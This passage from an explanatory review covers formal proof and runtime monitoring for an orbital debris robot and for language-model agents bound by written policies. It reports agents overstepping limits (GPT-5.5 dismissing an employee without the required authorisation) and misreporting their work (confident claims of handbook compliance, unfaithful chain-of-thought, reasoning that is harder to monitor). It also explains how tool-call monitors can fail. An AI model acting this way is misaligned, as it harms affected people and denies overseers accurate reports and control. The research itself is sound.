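When the system shuts down, the provisional verdict becomes final. This convention lets a monitor check even a liveness property such as the drone's reporting rule, since a fire still unreported at shutdown counts as a violation.

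Limits on error rates need a language that is more expressive than simple temporal logic and can count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that simple temporal logic can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps but cannot limit the rate of false alarms over a moving period.

A monitor can also miss what the system misses. If it relies on the drone's own detector to identify bystanders, it will report no violation when the detector misses someone. To find the 20 expected violations, the fleet's owner would need a second sensor or people to review a sample of the footage.

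Explainability is harder to monitor than a deadline. A monitor needs only two timestamps to check that a message arrived within three seconds of an abort, but it also needs a record of the controller's actual decision to check that the message was true. Whether the operator could rule out other causes depends on runs that did not happen, and the log doesn't show whether the operator understood the message.

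Fleet records can help with the question about other causes, since a thousand logged aborts provide 499,500 pairs to compare. If the two aborts in any pair looked identical to the operator but had different causes, the display fails the requirement. Finding no such pair would be encouraging but would not prove the display adequate, because a rare cause may not have occurred yet.

### Catching a spent rocket motor

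Farrell and colleagues applied both proof and monitoring to a robot that removes debris from orbit. The robot uses a camera to find a good place to grip a spent rocket motor, closes its gripper there and pulls the motor closer. Its software already existed when they began verifying it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that the study had 20 requirements, which the researchers wrote in FRET.

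They rewrote the part of the software that chooses a grip in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved, for example, that the program picks the best-scoring grip among the suitable ones it has calculated and raises a flag if it finds none. But the Dafny program is a simplified version of the robot's Python code, with its own replacements for the library functions the Python code uses. One replacement returns the original camera data if filtering would remove every point. They added this safeguard to prove that the data are never empty, so this proof applies to the robot only if its Python code does the same.

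Monitors checked eight requirements using logs from a simulator and from a laboratory testbed with real robot arms. Two requirements that held in simulation failed on the hardware:

| Requirement | Original value | What happened on the hardware | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling distance | 0.3–0.5 cm | A safety mode stopped the arm sooner | 0.2–0.5 cm |
| Grip force | 180 N | The gripper could not always reach 180 N, its maximum | 100–180 N |

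In both cases, the researchers changed the requirement instead of the robot. They based the new force range on experiments and the new pulling range on what had happened in similar real cases. The changes may well have been right, but they make the later passes on the same testbed less informative.

They also tested the monitors by reducing the grip force to about 40 N. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation about 134 seconds after the robot first gripped the target. Because the monitors were reading a log, they could not have prevented the slip. A single test with the force so far below the limit is also weak evidence that the monitors would catch subtler faults.

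The researchers neither proved three of the requirements nor built monitors for them. One was that the target must not be moving, which they ensured by keeping it still. In orbit, the robot would have to check this itself.

### Agents that follow written policies

Ordinary code chooses the debris robot's grip, but in an agent built on a language model, the learned model chooses the actions. The agent reads a request and issues commands, known as tool calls, to other software. Its rules are often just a document it has been told to follow. *SoK* describes proofs about an entire system like this as currently impractical.

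*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow such documents. It contains 65 office tasks, each governed by its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs check 824 criteria, of which 592 cover actions the handbook requires and 232 cover actions it forbids. An agent passes a trial only if it meets every criterion for the task. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores. Models have improved since then, and a later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 52.3%.

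One handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. When a vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and dismissed the employee anyway.

Low scores can also come from unclear policies. The 2025 benchmark τ²-bench includes tasks in which agents serve airline customers. The airline policy forbids changes to the cheapest class of ticket but allows any customer to upgrade, and it doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identified 15 such gaps in the airline policy and two in a retail one. The gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Excluding those tasks raised GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5%, so ambiguity explains only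 a small part of its failures.

### Checks placed around an agent's actions

Engineers cannot yet prove that a language model will follow a policy, but they can check each tool call before it takes effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four small programs that inspect an airline's database and block forbidden changes, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. Without these checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's observed failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

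The checks increased the model's success rate by 12.4 percentage points, and by almost the same amount in a repeat with new random seeds. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, which made no mistakes in 161 blocks. Another check was right only 5% of the time it blocked something, so a check can also cause errors.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use temporal logic for this purpose. In their example, a travel policy requires an agent to check the distance before it books anything:

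¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

As in the drone's stop-button formula, W keeps the ban in force until the agent checks the distance. This rule alone would allow an agent to do nothing, so a second rule requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. The software blocks calls that would make compliance impossible and suggests calls that would bring the agent closer to finishing.

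| Agent | Tasks | Attempts that must succeed | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Reddy and colleagues) | Airline | One | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (Reddy and colleagues) | Airline | One | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (Anand and colleagues) | Operations | All five | 62% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anand and colleagues) | Retail | All five | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 (Anand and colleagues) | Banking | All five | 0% | 76% |
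| Qwen3.6 (Anand and colleagues) | Banking | All five | 82% | 90% |

Most of Anand and colleagues' figures have a standard error of four to seven points, so the small gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance. In the banking tasks, the weakest agent gained the most. None of these agents is among the strongest current models, which may gain less.

Requiring several successes in a row matters because agents are inconsistent. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), GPT-5.4 without a policy guard succeeded in 64% of its attempts at the airline tasks, but it completed only 46% of the tasks in all four attempts. With the paper's method, which guides the agent through the whole task, the figures were 77.5% and 62%.

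Checks on tool calls have the same weak point as the drone's warning rule. In MENTOR, one language model translates the policy into formulas, and another classifies tool outputs written in ordinary language. If the second model labels a 300 km trip as longer than 500 km, the software will allow a flight that the policy forbids. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation process does not guarantee correct formulas. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of monitoring also depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express. If the trace omits who approved a payment, no formula can detect approval by the wrong person.

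### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can fluently explain anything it does. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer without opening the patient's laboratory results, which had expired the day before. It then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Such a report fails Schwammberger's requirement that an explanation be correct.

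Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer by giving 12 models questions with hints. When a hint influenced the response, the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of cases, with a range across models from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measurement is uncertain, since one model's score fell from 81.0% to 71.9% when the same responses were judged a second way. Planted hints are also unusual, so these figures do not show how often a deployed agent misstates its reasons.

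*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes are necessary for its answer. Most of the 16 models tested wrote steps that were mostly unnecessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. How reliably a model's written reasoning explains its decisions can therefore vary from one field to another.

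Other evidence supports self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped a second model predict how it would answer related questions. This held for every model tested. The finding is compatible with the other results because explanations can be informative on average and still omit the decisive reason in a particular case. The average may be enough for an operator deciding how far to trust an agent, but an accident investigator needs to know why the agent acted as it did in one event.

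Newer models may make this harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor than its predecessors'. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning is and how many harmful actions escape a monitor. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of these indicators.

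For now, the most reliable explanations of an agent's behaviour come from external checks on its actions. If a program blocks a booking because the agent has not checked the distance, the message "blocked: no distance check" gives the real reason for the block. The message doesn't show why the agent tried to make the booking.

### Errors that only one method finds

The best argument for proof is that it finds design errors that tests are likely to miss. Suppose a drone has a dangerous fault that appears only when its battery becomes critical just after it sounds an alarm, which happens once in 10,000 flights. A programme of 1,000 test flights would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, but a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a year would encounter it about ten times annually. A model checker finds the fault however rare it is, provided that the model includes the battery and the alarm.

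The best argument for testing and monitoring is that they can reveal differences between the model and the deployed system without anyone listing them in advance. Nobody had to predict that a safety mode would shorten the debris robot's pull, because the log recorded the arm stopping early. For learned components, tests are often the only evidence available.

These arguments concern different errors, so neither refutes the other. Engineers can still disagree about how to split a limited budget between proof and testing. More should go to proof when a system's decisions follow explicit rules and dangerous combinations are rare, and more to testing when most failures come from sensing or from a learned choice of action, as with the drone's 20 missed bystanders.

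### Measuring how much assurance carries over

Researchers could settle much of this by making predictions before deployment. For each verified requirement, they would list the assumptions behind the proof, measure how often each one fails, and calculate the expected number of violations. After a year of operation, reviewers who did not rely on the system's own sensors would count the actual violations and sort them by cause:

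| Cause of the violation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A listed assumption failed, about as often as predicted | The proof carries over as expected |
| A listed assumption failed much more often than predicted | The tests did not match real conditions |
| Something that nobody had listed | The model left out part of the system |
| The design broke the rule although every assumption held | The proof or the translation into code was wrong |

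The prediction for the drone fleet is 20 violations. If violations are independent, chance could easily explain a count of 24, but not a count of 60. Results from one fleet would not show whether such predictions hold for other machines. If they held for a dozen different systems, regulators would have grounds to accept a proof together with measured failure rates. If most violations came from unlisted causes, regulators would have reason to require much more field testing.

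A similar study of language-model agents would need experts to compare the formulas with the original policy and to review a sample of the actions the checks allowed. Benchmark success rates can't replace this review because they don't separate mistakes by the agent from mistakes in the formulas or in the labels on tool outputs.
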